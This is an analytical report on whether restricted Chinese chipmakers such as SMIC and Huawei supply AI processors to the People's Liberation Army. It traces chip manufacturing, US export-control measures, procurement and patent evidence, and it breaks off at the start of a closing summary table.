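# Whether Restricted Chinese Chipmakers Will Supply the Chinese Military's AI Systems

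## What the restricted chipmakers are and what military AI uses chips for

The restricted Chinese chipmakers are companies that design or manufacture chips in China and need a US licence to buy American-controlled technology. The best known are Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), and Huawei, a telecommunications company that designs the country's leading artificial intelligence (AI) processors. In 2020 the US government began to require licences for sales to SMIC because the goods might end up serving the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Since then, the PLA has asked Chinese companies for thousands of AI products, from software that tracks ships to systems that advise commanders, and SMIC has learned to make the kind of processor that runs large AI models. This doesn't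 prove that the PLA's software runs on SMIC's chips. Several companies handle a chip between its design and the finished computer, and supply to the military can start or fail at any of them.

### How an AI chip is made

An AI accelerator is a processor for training AI models (building them from data) or for inference (running a finished model). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes that people use "chip" to mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the complete package, which holds one or more dies together with memory. A package can contain two processor dies, so the number of dies can exceed the number of finished chips.

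Chipmaking begins with a design, a plan for billions of transistors that engineers draw up in specialised software. Huawei designs its chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon, and other Chinese designers of AI chips include Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that only American companies had mature software for designing chips of this class in 2023. Industry officials told CSIS researchers that Huawei had most likely used a pirated copy.

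A fab, or chip factory, then builds the design on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines coat the wafer, project a pattern onto it with light, etch the pattern into the surface, and repeat these steps for each layer. The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into dies. The projection step, lithography, largely determines how small the features can be. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of a much shorter wavelength than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and can draw finer lines in a single exposure. The Dutch company ASML supplies all complete EUV machines, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China at the US government's request. Chinese fabs can buy some DUV machines.

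A fab without EUV can still make fine features by multipatterning, or splitting the pattern for one layer over several exposures. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error, so the fab produces fewer wafers at a higher cost. SMIC used this method and was selling 7-nanometre (7nm) class chips by July 2022 at the latest. The "7nm" label refers to a manufacturing generation, not the size of any one part. Those first chips were for cryptocurrency mining and were fairly simple, because they lacked dense on-chip memory. In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a much more complex processor made on SMIC's improved process, N+2. CSIS points out that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had mass-produced 7nm chips without EUV by 2018, so the method was already proven. By Epoch AI's figures, SMIC's best process in mass production today, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors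 into a square millimetre, compared with roughly 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest processors use.

Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so the yield (the share of dies that work) falls exponentially as die area grows. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei moved from two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each in the Ascend 910C, its most capable AI chip of 2025, to two of about 400 square millimetres each in the Ascend 950.

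SMIC may not remain the only Chinese manufacturer of such dies. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, relayed South Korean reports in May 2025 that Huawei directly or indirectly controls seven semiconductor firms with 11 fabs. The firms include SiEn in Qingdao and PXW (PengXinWei), Pensun and SwaySure in Shenzhen. Some of the plants make memory or chips for phones and household devices, so fewer than 11 are available for AI. Their ownership is also unsettled. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025), which draws on the Financial Times, describes new fabs intended to supply Huawei whose ownership is unclear, and Huawei denies that it plans fabs of its own. SemiAnalysis wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that it believes Huawei owns and operates them. According to TrendForce, PXW has become a base for Huawei's chip development and pilot production.

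Most large accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of ordinary memory dies stacked to feed the processor quickly. China's main hope for producing it is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), with a smaller contribution from a firm called XMC. According to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type, although only 20 to 30 percent of its output worked. Huawei has partly designed around the shortage. One version of its Ascend 950 probably uses slower memory, closer to the kind in phones, which suits the stage of inference that requires heavy calculation but moves less data.

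Packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM by placing them side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with very dense copper wiring. A failure at this stage can waste every good die in the package. Huawei depends on manufacturing partners for this work, though SemiAnalysis says the company aims to own processor manufacturing, memory and packaging.

Finally, a server maker mounts the packages on circuit boards and adds networking, power and cooling. Huawei builds its own systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, so that the number of chips can make up for their weaker individual performance. Inspur, another Chinese server maker, appears with Huawei and SMIC on a Pentagon list of alleged military companies, which Tom's Hardware covered in *US DoD adds CXMT, CATL, Tencent to list of companies*.

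A Chinese-branded chip may contain parts made by foreign firms. Epoch AI reports that investigators who took apart a Huawei Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large quantities of such parts in 2024 and 2025. An Ascend chip in a military server would therefore link Huawei to the PLA, but showing that SMIC was also involved would require examining the silicon inside.

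### What "restricted" means in law

The US government has acted against SMIC under several laws, and people often confuse these actions. First, in a letter dated 25 September 2020, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, wrote that SMIC and its subsidiaries posed "an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military end use" (quoted in Bloomberg's *U.S. Imposes Restrictions on Exports to China's Top Chipmaker*, 2020). Suppliers of certain equipment now had to apply for individual licences. This reversed the department's position from earlier that year, when it had told applicants that they did not need "military end user" licences to sell to SMIC, according to Fox Business' *U.S. tightens exports to China's chipmaker SMIC, citing risk of military use*. SMIC responded that it served only civilian and commercial customers, according to the South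 China Morning Post's *US tightens exports to China's biggest chip maker SMIC*.

The legal test behind the letter is broad. Wisconsin Project's *Sweeping U.S. Lists Seek to Restrict Trade and Investment*, a 2021 guide to these rules, explains that in April 2020 the department widened "military end use" to include any activity that supports or contributes to the operation, maintenance or production of military items. The letter describes a risk under that definition but does not assert that a particular chip had reached a particular weapon.

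On 3 December 2020 the Defense Department added SMIC to its list of companies it considers owned or controlled by the Chinese military, as Alper and Pamuk (2020) reported in *United States adds China's SMIC and CNOOC to Defense blacklist*. An executive order from the previous month barred Americans from trading in listed companies' securities. In June 2021 the Pentagon replaced that list with another, under Section 1260H of a defence law. The version of 8 June 2026 names 188 entities, including SMIC, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC, according to TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026). Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing or renewing contracts directly with listed firms, and a ban on indirect contracts follows a year later, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*.

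Being on this list does not prove that a company supplies the PLA. A company operating in the United States can qualify by contributing to "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of making civilian technology available to the military. The Wisconsin Project notes that the statutory definition of a contributor includes companies that have research partnerships with the industry ministry, and even those located in a designated enterprise zone. The list can also change without explanation. A version that the Pentagon published and immediately withdrew in February 2026 appeared to drop CXMT and YMTC, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), but the June version kept both.

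On 18 December 2020, the U.S. Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties to which exports need a licence. This restricted SMIC more than any other measure that names the company. The department cited evidence of activities between SMIC and "entities of concern" in China's military industry. It announced a presumption of denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below and said it would judge other applications case by case.

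That wording left a large loophole, because nearly all the machines that can make 10nm chips can also make older ones, so very few are uniquely required for either. Industry sources told CSIS that fabs sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their equipment from one chip generation to the next. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the department approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for SMIC's suppliers. It did not typically refuse applications for SMIC's most advanced plants until after August 2021.

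Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, originally over sales to Iran. In 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule to extend the controls to chips that foreign factories made with American technology. This cut Huawei off from TSMC and pushed it towards SMIC, whose fortunes have been linked to Huawei's ever since.

On 7 October 2022 the United States extended its restrictions from individual companies to China as a whole, limiting sales of advanced chipmaking equipment. The rules also covered spare parts, software updates, maintenance and expert advice, and aimed to push Chinese fabs back to technology older than 14nm. SMIC's 2023 phone processor showed that the rules had not done so. The United States has since amended them, and in December 2024 it tightened controls on certain high-bandwidth memory (HBM) products.

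The export controls all restrict what the chipmakers can buy. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Adds Seventy Seven Parties to Export Blacklist* (2020), a law firm's summary, states that the Entity List requirement applies when a listed company is the purchaser, consignee or end user of controlled goods. The rules can make it harder for SMIC to obtain an etching machine, but they do not stop it from selling a finished processor to a Chinese military customer, or to a server maker with a military customer. SMIC already sells mostly to customers in China, who provided 90.8 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

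### Where military AI runs

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the fullest public picture of what the PLA wants from AI. It draws on more than 9,000 unclassified requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting. They show what units asked for, but not whether anyone delivered it.

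The examples below come from that collection. Probasco and colleagues group the requests by military function, not by hardware, so the last column is an inference from the nature of each task.

| Use | Examples of what the PLA requested | Where it would most likely run |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognition | Helping missiles tell targets from background clutter; combining satellite, radar and video images | In the missile for the final approach; on a server or in a data centre for combined imagery |
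| Command support | Forecasting events from news and other public data; coordinating several large models | In a data centre, with a local server for a field headquarters |
| Drones | Controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles | In each aircraft for flying and sensing; on a local server for coordination |
| Cyber operations | Hunting for intruders on a network and tracing attacks to their origin | On a local server in the network; in a data centre for large models |
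| Simulation | Modelling how information spreads through social networks; rehearsing psychological manipulation | In a data centre |

Most of these cases depend on speed, power and communications. A missile has only moments to pick out a ship and little electricity to spare, and an enemy may jam its radio link, so the model has to be small enough to run on an onboard chip. A drone has much the same limits, even if a controller on the ground assigns its task.

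A base or a ship has room for a rack of servers. One request in the collection called for more than 1,000 cameras, and another for storage for at least five million faces and five million vehicles. Keeping the servers nearby avoids burdening the network with that much video, and the system would still work if someone cut the line to a distant site.

Data centres handle work that needs many accelerators at once, including large language models, big simulations, and the modelling of ocean conditions that helps in the search for submarines. For the ocean projects, Probasco and colleagues found separate requests for data storage and computing power. Training also happens in data centres, so a weapon with no advanced chip inside it can still depend on advanced chips. For example, engineers may train a missile's recognition model on a cluster of advanced chips and then load the finished model onto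 a much simpler chip.

Most military electronics don't need advanced chips. The analyst Paul Triolo told the South China Morning Post in *US-China tech war* that most basic military systems "use mature-node semiconductors", meaning chips from older manufacturing generations. Many of the chips in current American weapons are also older than those in an 8-bit Nintendo console, according to ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge*. China makes older chips without difficulty. Its larger manufacturers made about 484 billion integrated circuits of all kinds in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015, as Wang (2026) reports in *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*. American controls on advanced technology will not deprive the PLA of the chips in an ordinary radio or guidance unit. The PLA's supply is in doubt only for advanced processors, roughly the 7nm class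 and better, and the memory that the largest of them need.

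## Tracing a chip from the fab to a military unit

A claim that a chipmaker supplies the military can mean at least five things. The weakest is that the PLA uses software trained on the company's chips, and the strongest is that a defence institute designed its own chip and paid the company to make it. People often cite evidence for one meaning as if it proved another, so the table lists the meanings in order, with the kind of proof each would need.

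| Level of supply | What the military gets | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Software that someone trained on the fab's chips | The developer's account of its training hardware, and evidence that a unit runs the model |
| Computing time | Use of the chips in someone else's data centre | A rental contract or the operator's account records |
| Server | Machines that contain the chips | A contract award, a parts list, and an inspection of the silicon |
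| Embedded chip | A weapon or vehicle with the chip built in | A dismantled system or production documents |
| Direct order | A chip that a defence institute designed and the fab made | A manufacturing order, or a die whose features identify the fab |

How much the fab can know about the final user also differs. It cannot learn who downloads a model, but it may know the name of a defence institute that places the order itself.

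### Models and rented computing time

The PLA's interest in Chinese AI models is easy to show. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that in six months of 2025, the PLA sought tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in dozens of procurement documents. In an October 2025 Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times, a US State Department spokesperson said DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations.

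It is harder to show which chips trained the models. According to a November 2026 item in DIGITIMES's *News tagged Ascend* (2026), DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the core training hardware for its next model, V5, in 2027. If it does and the PLA adopts V5 as it adopted the earlier models, the weakest of the five claims would be true of Huawei's chips.

In June 2026 a Shenzhen team finished post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on a cluster of Ascend 910C chips, according to *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 金融界. Post-training adjusts an existing model and takes far less computing than building one from scratch. The cluster used more than 30 percent of its theoretical computing capacity, a rate the team described as fit for industrial work.

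One partner in that project was the Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology. The institute is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities that *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes as closely affiliated with the defence sector. The team also worked with a Shenzhen AI computing platform. 金融界 mentions no military purpose, so the project is not a case of the PLA renting Huawei chips, but it shows how ordinary such an arrangement would look. A defence-linked university can join a civilian project and use a shared cluster. The cluster's operator may know the university without knowing what its researchers will do with the results, and SMIC, several companies further back in the supply chain, would not know either of these things.

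Nor does the project show that SMIC was involved at all, since an Ascend 910C can contain TSMC's dies.

These two kinds of supply are weak grounds for accusing a chipmaker, but they are hard to stop with export controls. A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. If Washington cut off a fab's equipment the day after training ended, the PLA would still have the model and would need only enough chips to run it.

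### Servers: the case of Shanxi 100 Trust

The server route has five steps: SMIC makes the die, Huawei builds it into an accelerator, an integrator buys the accelerator and builds it into a server for sale, the military buys the server through a tender, and a unit installs it.

SMIC's role ends when the finished wafers leave the fab. It knows that Huawei's design subsidiary ordered them and how many, and its engineers can tell an AI processor from a phone chip, but it doesn't need to know where each die goes next. TSMC's experience suggests that a foundry may learn little about its chips' destination even when it has reason to ask. The American ban on supplying Huawei gave TSMC a strong legal motive to check its customers, but its dies still ended up in Huawei's accelerators.

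Huawei is much closer to the user. It makes the Ascend accelerators and the Kunpeng general-purpose processors that run the rest of a server. Huawei knows the name of any integrator that buys from it directly, rather than through a distributor, and can look up what that integrator does. It may learn more when a customer asks for software or repairs. Huawei declined to comment when Reuters asked about military use of its chips.

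The best-documented integrator is Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private company in northern China. Its product page advertises domestically made core components, and Cheung and Lau found that its computing equipment relies mainly on Kunpeng and Ascend chips. The company is eligible for classified work, so it can compete with state-owned firms for military orders. It has won defence contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of renminbi (several million US dollars) from the PLA and from bodies such as the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned maker of rockets and spacecraft.

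100 Trust also has large contracts to supply domestic hardware to state-owned finance companies. An accelerator that Huawei ships to 100 Trust could therefore end up at a finance company or a military base, and Huawei might not know which when it receives the order.

The tender is the link that outsiders can see, but it leaves two gaps. First, the presence of Ascend chips in the machines under military contract is an inference from Cheung and Lau's strong evidence on what 100 Trust generally builds and who has bought from it. The inference is good because the contracts were for AI hardware and Ascend is the company's main AI chip, but a server can have a Kunpeng processor and no Ascend accelerator. Second, a contract award doesn't show that the machines arrived or what anyone used them for, and CASC is a state company that may or may not pass the equipment to a military unit.

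Reuters saw Cheung and Lau's findings before publication and partly checked them by reviewing procurement notices and patents itself. It found that PLA affiliates were seeking and using Huawei chips. It could not verify all the tenders or confirm Cheung's statement that the PLA had turned more to contractors claiming to use only domestic hardware. 100 Trust did not answer Reuters' questions about its dealings with Huawei and the PLA.

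This evidence makes it very likely that the PLA has bought servers with Huawei chips in them. Whether SMIC made the dies in those chips depends partly on the servers' age. Huawei's stock of TSMC dies is finite, so a server bought in late 2026 is more likely to contain a Chinese-made die than one bought when 100 Trust was winning the contracts that Cheung and Lau describe.

Like 100 Trust, many of the PLA's AI suppliers are private. Private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools that Cheung and Lau examined. McFaul and colleagues studied a wider range of military AI contracts from 2023 and 2024, and found that most of the biggest winners were state-owned groups and defence-linked institutes. But close to three-quarters of the organisations that won at least two contracts reported no state ownership, and the vast majority of those were not under US sanctions. A chipmaker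 that tried to keep its products from the PLA by screening buyers against American lists would miss most of these suppliers.

### Chips built into weapons and vehicles

The leading example of an embedded chip comes from Landship Information Technology, a Chinese company that fits AI systems into military vehicles, including those of the state-owned arms maker Norinco. In a February 2025 white paper promoting the company's services, Landship researchers wrote that its technology, built on Huawei chips, could rapidly identify targets in satellite images and coordinate with radars and aircraft to carry out an operation.

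In the same month, Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's AI and can do combat-support work on its own at 50 kilometres per hour. The Reuters investigation describes both announcements but doesn't link the P60 to a Huawei chip. It establishes that Landship works on Norinco vehicles and advertised a Huawei-based targeting system.

Even the narrower claim rests on a sales document. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the papers it reviewed had been built. It is also unclear where Landship's system would run. A server at a headquarters can search satellite images for targets and send the results to a vehicle by radio. If the system works that way, the Huawei chips would be in the server, and this would be an example of chips used in servers rather than in vehicles.

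Smaller processors may reach a vehicle or a drone more easily. Cheung and Lau cite PLA researchers who say that advanced reasoning can run on Ascend and Kirin processors because DeepSeek needs only modest computing power. Kirin is Huawei's family of phone chips, and SMIC made the one in the Mate 60 Pro. A weapons developer could in principle build a prototype around such a chip, and SMIC couldn't distinguish that chip from the millions that go into phones. Huawei would be more likely to notice, because a company that designs a processor into a vehicle usually needs its supplier to provide technical documents and commit to years of supply.

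### Direct orders: SMIC and the defence electronics group CETC

The main public allegation that SMIC deals directly with China's defence industry comes from an August 2020 report by CIRA, the research arm of the American defence contractor SOS International. According to CIRA's own summary, SMIC had various ties to the defence sector, including a continuing relationship with China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned developer of military electronics. The Washington Post (2020) cited the report that September, when the Pentagon disclosed that it was considering trade restrictions on SMIC.

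In its immediate response, *Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation Responses to Media on the U.S. Government's Consideration* (2020), SMIC said, "We have no relationship with the Chinese military." It added that it manufactured only for civilian and commercial users, that it had held a trusted status with the US export-control agency in and before 2016, and that American officials had visited it several times.

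The allegation and the denial could both be accurate. CETC is a company, so SMIC could do business with it and still maintain that it had no relationship with the armed forces. A "relationship" with CETC could also mean that SMIC makes chips to CETC's designs, shares research with it, or buys something from it, and only the first would count as supplying chips. SMIC's promise about its end users is weak because a foundry can vouch for the companies that place orders but has to take their word for who uses the product. The American visits took place before SMIC could make 7nm chips.

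CETC won more AI contracts than any other state-owned group in the data that McFaul and colleagues collected, followed by CASC and Norinco. It also has its own processor designs. 陶 (2026) identified one of them, the H8100, as the product of a CETC company in *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位*, an October commentary on a government list of approved processors. 陶 doesn't name the fab that makes the chip. An investigator trying to settle the old question about SMIC and CETC could start by buying an H8100 and examining the die.

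Even a direct order can reach a fab through a middleman, so a buyer can get wafers from SMIC without being its customer. In April 2026, for example, a company in Zhangjiagang, near Shanghai, offered 25 wafers from SMIC's 110nm process and 12 from another Chinese foundry in a public procurement bid in Shanghai. The details appear in 张家港瑞晶半导体有限公司's *关于符合本国产品标准的声明函* (2026), its signed declaration that the goods were Chinese-made. Nothing in the declaration is military, and 110nm is far too old a process for AI accelerators. When an order comes through a middleman, the fab would see the design but might see only the middleman's name on the order.

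In 2026 American officials accused SMIC of directly supplying Iran's military. Two unnamed senior officials told Reuters that SMIC had begun sending chipmaking tools to Iran about a year earlier, according to *China's top chipmaker has supplied chipmaking tech to Iran military* (Holland and Alper, 26 March 2026). One of them said the work "almost certainly included technical training". The Chinese foreign ministry accused the media of publishing "false information" (Dawn, *China blasts 'false' news after report says chipmaker supplying Iran*, 2026), but its spokesman also told reporters that he was not familiar with the situation (Daily Times, 2026), which makes the denial less informative.

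The accusation concerns machines and training, so it adds nothing to the evidence that SMIC's chips reach the PLA. If it is true, it suggests that SMIC would be willing to supply the PLA, since a company prepared to equip a foreign military at war with the United States would hardly hesitate to equip its own country's. But the accusation deserves little weight until someone produces a shipping record or one of the machines, because the officials gave no names, Reuters published no documents, and the United States had been at war with Iran for a month.

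### Whether a chipmaker could refuse

On the server route, SMIC never receives a military order that it could refuse. To keep its dies out of 100 Trust's machines, it would have to either stop making Ascend dies or require Huawei to control every resale. The practical issue is therefore whether SMIC could refuse to supply Huawei, and whether Huawei could refuse to sell to integrators that serve the PLA.

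State ownership gives Beijing some influence over whether a chipmaker supplies the military. When the Pentagon added SMIC to its list of Chinese military companies in 2020, Sayari, a company that sells data from corporate records, pointed to public records showing Chinese government investment in SMIC. An investor can appoint directors and withhold money, but investment alone doesn't show that officials choose SMIC's customers.

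Military-civil fusion relies mostly on incentives. McFaul and colleagues explain that Hu Jintao introduced the strategy in 2007 and Xi Jinping made it central to defence policy. It aims to give the PLA access to civilian technology and to bring more competition into a sluggish defence industry, partly by making it easier for civilian firms to bid. Registered military suppliers can get subsidies and a better reputation, and a company that performs well on a public contract may be invited to bid for more profitable private ones. Nearly 3,800 organisations bid for the AI contracts in their data, and fewer than half won anything. The PLA doesn't need to compel an integrator to sell to it when so many are competing to do so, though McFaul and colleagues can't tell whether the policy caused this competition.

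There is more direct evidence of official control over SMIC. Chinese officials have responded to a shortage of Nvidia chips by intervening in how SMIC distributes its AI chips and giving Huawei priority, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in OODA Loop's *China's AI chip pivot accelerates as US export restrictions bite*. This fits CSIS's account of March 2023, when the government reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and the equipment makers AMEC and Naura at the centre of a national drive for self-reliance in chips, with Huawei effectively in the lead. Neither account mentions an order on the military's behalf. But if officials can tell SMIC whom to serve first, SMIC could not drop Huawei on its own, and officials could presumably give a defence customer priority too.

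Huawei has sought approval to sell to sensitive parts of the state. On 26 May 2026, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and a second official body, which deals with the protection of state secrets, published a notice listing nine Chinese AI processors that had passed a security and reliability assessment. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* (Li, 2026) names the second body as the National Secrecy Science and Technology Evaluation Center. The scheme had not covered AI chips before. The notice, No. 2 of 2026, includes Huawei's Ascend 310 and Ascend 910, two chips from Alibaba, and one each from Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads, according to DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026). All nine received Level I, the lowest grade, valid for three years.

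The list is a buying guide for government agencies, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure, not a military list. But designers choose whether to submit a chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*, so a submission is some evidence of their intentions. MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026), a summary of the official statement, reports that the assessment also covers a product's whole life, including the developer's ability to keep supplying and maintaining it. A company that wants this approval is presenting itself as a supplier the state can rely on for years, and would find it awkward to then turn down a ministry or a defence contractor.

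Absence from the list does not indicate refusal. Cambricon was missing in May, but Tom's Hardware notes that it had joined Huawei on a separate state procurement list the previous December. Kunlunxin, the chip company that grew out of Baidu, was also missing, but its M100 gained Level I in the next notice.

That later notice, No. 3 of 2026, also gave Huawei higher grades. The Ascend 950 reached Level II, which 陶 interprets as admission to work with sensitive data, such as government AI models. Huawei's Kunpeng 950 server processor reached Level III, the top grade, for which assessors examine whether the key steps of design and production take place in China. A Level III certificate is therefore decent evidence that a Chinese fab made the processor, though it doesn't name the fab. A Level I certificate is much weaker evidence, given that at least one Ascend 910C contained TSMC dies.

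### Testing the claim that supply is inevitable

In 2023, CSIS analysts wrote that SMIC's ability to make advanced chips "will inevitably be made available to the Chinese military", if that had not happened already. They gave this claim one sentence and did not argue for it at length, so support for it has to come from the circumstances. Huawei leads a state-backed team, and the government treats self-sufficiency in chips as a matter of national security. However, a chipmaker might hold back for three reasons.

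In October 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, acknowledged that the company still could not fully meet domestic demand for Ascend chips, according to DIGITIMES. Any accelerator that goes to the military is therefore one that a cloud company can't buy. But the shortage would stop military supply only if the military came last in the queue, and nothing in the reported allocation system suggests that it would. Military orders may also be too small for the shortage to affect them. 100 Trust's defence contracts were worth several million dollars, and Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo told Reuters that China had more than enough domestic chips for all its military uses. Rizzo had an interest in saying so, because he was defending Nvidia against the charge that the PLA wanted its products. It would still be surprising if the PLA could get no chips while some capacity was going to phones.

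SMIC once had a stronger reason to be cautious about military sales, because a proven sale would have put much of its foreign business at risk. In its 2020 denial, it stressed that it served companies in the United States, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, and its Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 7.9 percent on the first trading day after news of the American restrictions (Fortune, 2020). Chinese customers now provide about nine-tenths of SMIC's revenue, so it has far less foreign business to protect.

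The threat of further sanctions has more force, because SMIC still needs foreign machines and parts. Industry experts told CSIS in 2023 that China's toolmakers together could produce less than 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment that a 7nm fab requires. But Washington has also imposed penalties for reasons other than military sales. In 2024 it cut SMIC's most advanced factory off from more American imports after it made a chip for a phone, according to Holland and Alper. In April 2026 the Commerce Department ordered American suppliers to stop selling equipment to several plants belonging to Hua Hong, another large Chinese chipmaker, and its subsidiary Huali. *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, describes the aim as denying China the tools for advanced AI. A chipmaker that sees others punished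 for technical progress has little to gain by turning away military business, since it will probably face the same treatment either way.

Sanctions can still affect how chips reach the military. If SMIC signed a contract with a missile institute, Washington could more easily justify cutting off the parts and service SMIC can still buy, and persuade allied governments to join in. Selling to Huawei doesn't add this risk, because those sales are already well known. A cautious SMIC would therefore avoid direct military orders and let its dies reach the PLA in other companies' servers, so that it could truthfully deny knowing the user.

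"Inevitably" is too strong for direct orders, which SMIC has reason to avoid and the PLA may not need. It is also unproven for weapons and vehicles. It is close to right for servers, because that supply doesn't depend on anyone at SMIC deciding to arm the PLA. The supply continues unless Huawei refuses to sell to companies like 100 Trust, and Huawei, under American sanctions since 2019, has little left to lose by selling.

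## Reading purchase records and patents for domestic chips

Chinese military units post many of their purchase requests and contract awards online, and researchers at military universities often name their hardware in patent applications. Analysts and journalists have searched both kinds of document to learn whose chips the PLA uses. Some report that it is moving to Huawei chips, while others report that it keeps asking for Nvidia's. Both findings can be true because the teams searched for different things.

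The Nvidia chips in these documents differ in age, speed and legal status. In autumn 2022 the US government banned sales of the A100 and the faster H100 to China. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers two slower versions, the A800 and H800, until the US government banned those too in October 2023. The H200 is newer and more powerful than all four. Since January 2026 the US government has allowed some H200 sales to China, but it normally refuses licences for blacklisted institutions.

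### What each study counted

*Silicon Twist*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides the earliest baseline. CSET identified 97 AI chips in 24 public contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. American companies such as Nvidia, Xilinx and Intel had designed nearly all of the chips. CSET found no orders for high-end AI chips designed by Huawei, Hygon or any other Chinese company.

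The sample is small, since 97 chips would fill only about a quarter of one Huawei CloudMatrix 384. If one contract in ten had been for Chinese chips, a random draw of 24 contracts would still have included none of them about 8 percent of the time. Based on the study, Chinese chips are therefore unlikely to have made up a large share of the PLA's open purchases that year, but the study could have missed a small share.

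For the next few years the evidence is thinner. C4ADS (2024), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and reported in August 2024 that 12 state-affiliated Chinese organisations had bought restricted Nvidia chips after the 2022 ban. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army*, a brief from the commercial data firm Datenna, reported no significant fall in the number of AI chips that PLA-linked buyers acquired after the ban. But Datenna did not separate American chips from Chinese ones, so the steady buying could mean that Nvidia chips kept arriving or that Chinese chips were replacing them.

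Signs of a change appear in 2025. Cheung and Lau, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, took their DeepSeek notices from a PLA purchasing site that posts about 25,000 notices a day, then looked at which companies had won the work. They concluded from the contracts of 100 Trust, the Huawei-based integrator, that defence demand for domestic AI hardware was already substantial. Cheung's statement that such contractors were gaining ground rests on several hundred tenders, but the article gives no earlier count for comparison, and Reuters could not confirm the statement.

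According to a Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times in October 2025, academics at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the "Seven Sons" universities had filed 35 patent applications in the previous two years that mentioned Nvidia's A100, and 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend. If no application mentioned both, Ascend appeared in 30 percent of the 50 applications.

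CSET returned to the subject in 2026 with far more documents. Probasco and colleagues found requests for Nvidia and AMD chips among their 9,000 PLA documents from 2023 and 2024, but they left most semiconductor requests for later work and did not count requests by technology. In April, McFaul and Bresnick reported in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that many PLA requests required domestic technology, while hundreds published between 2023 and 2026 asked for advanced American-designed hardware. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory requested 16 H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. McFaul and Bresnick wrote that they could not tell from their documents how widely the PLA uses American chips, and promised a fuller study of its computing requests.

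The largest count of named chip models comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises a study of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 through 2025. More than 540 name a specific accelerator. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Some of the A100 records may describe legal purchases, since the records begin well before the ban.

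Later work concentrates on universities. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* covers contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026, in which universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American chips for about $1.7 million. C4ADS (2026) says its findings are almost certainly an underestimate because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in documents. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs With Ties to Military* identified at least seven universities with military links that were seeking H200s. Baptista's (2026) *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, the newest of these reviews, drew on 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026.

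| Study | Period | Documents | Did it look for Chinese chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2020 | 24 contracts, 97 chips | Yes, and found no high-end ones |
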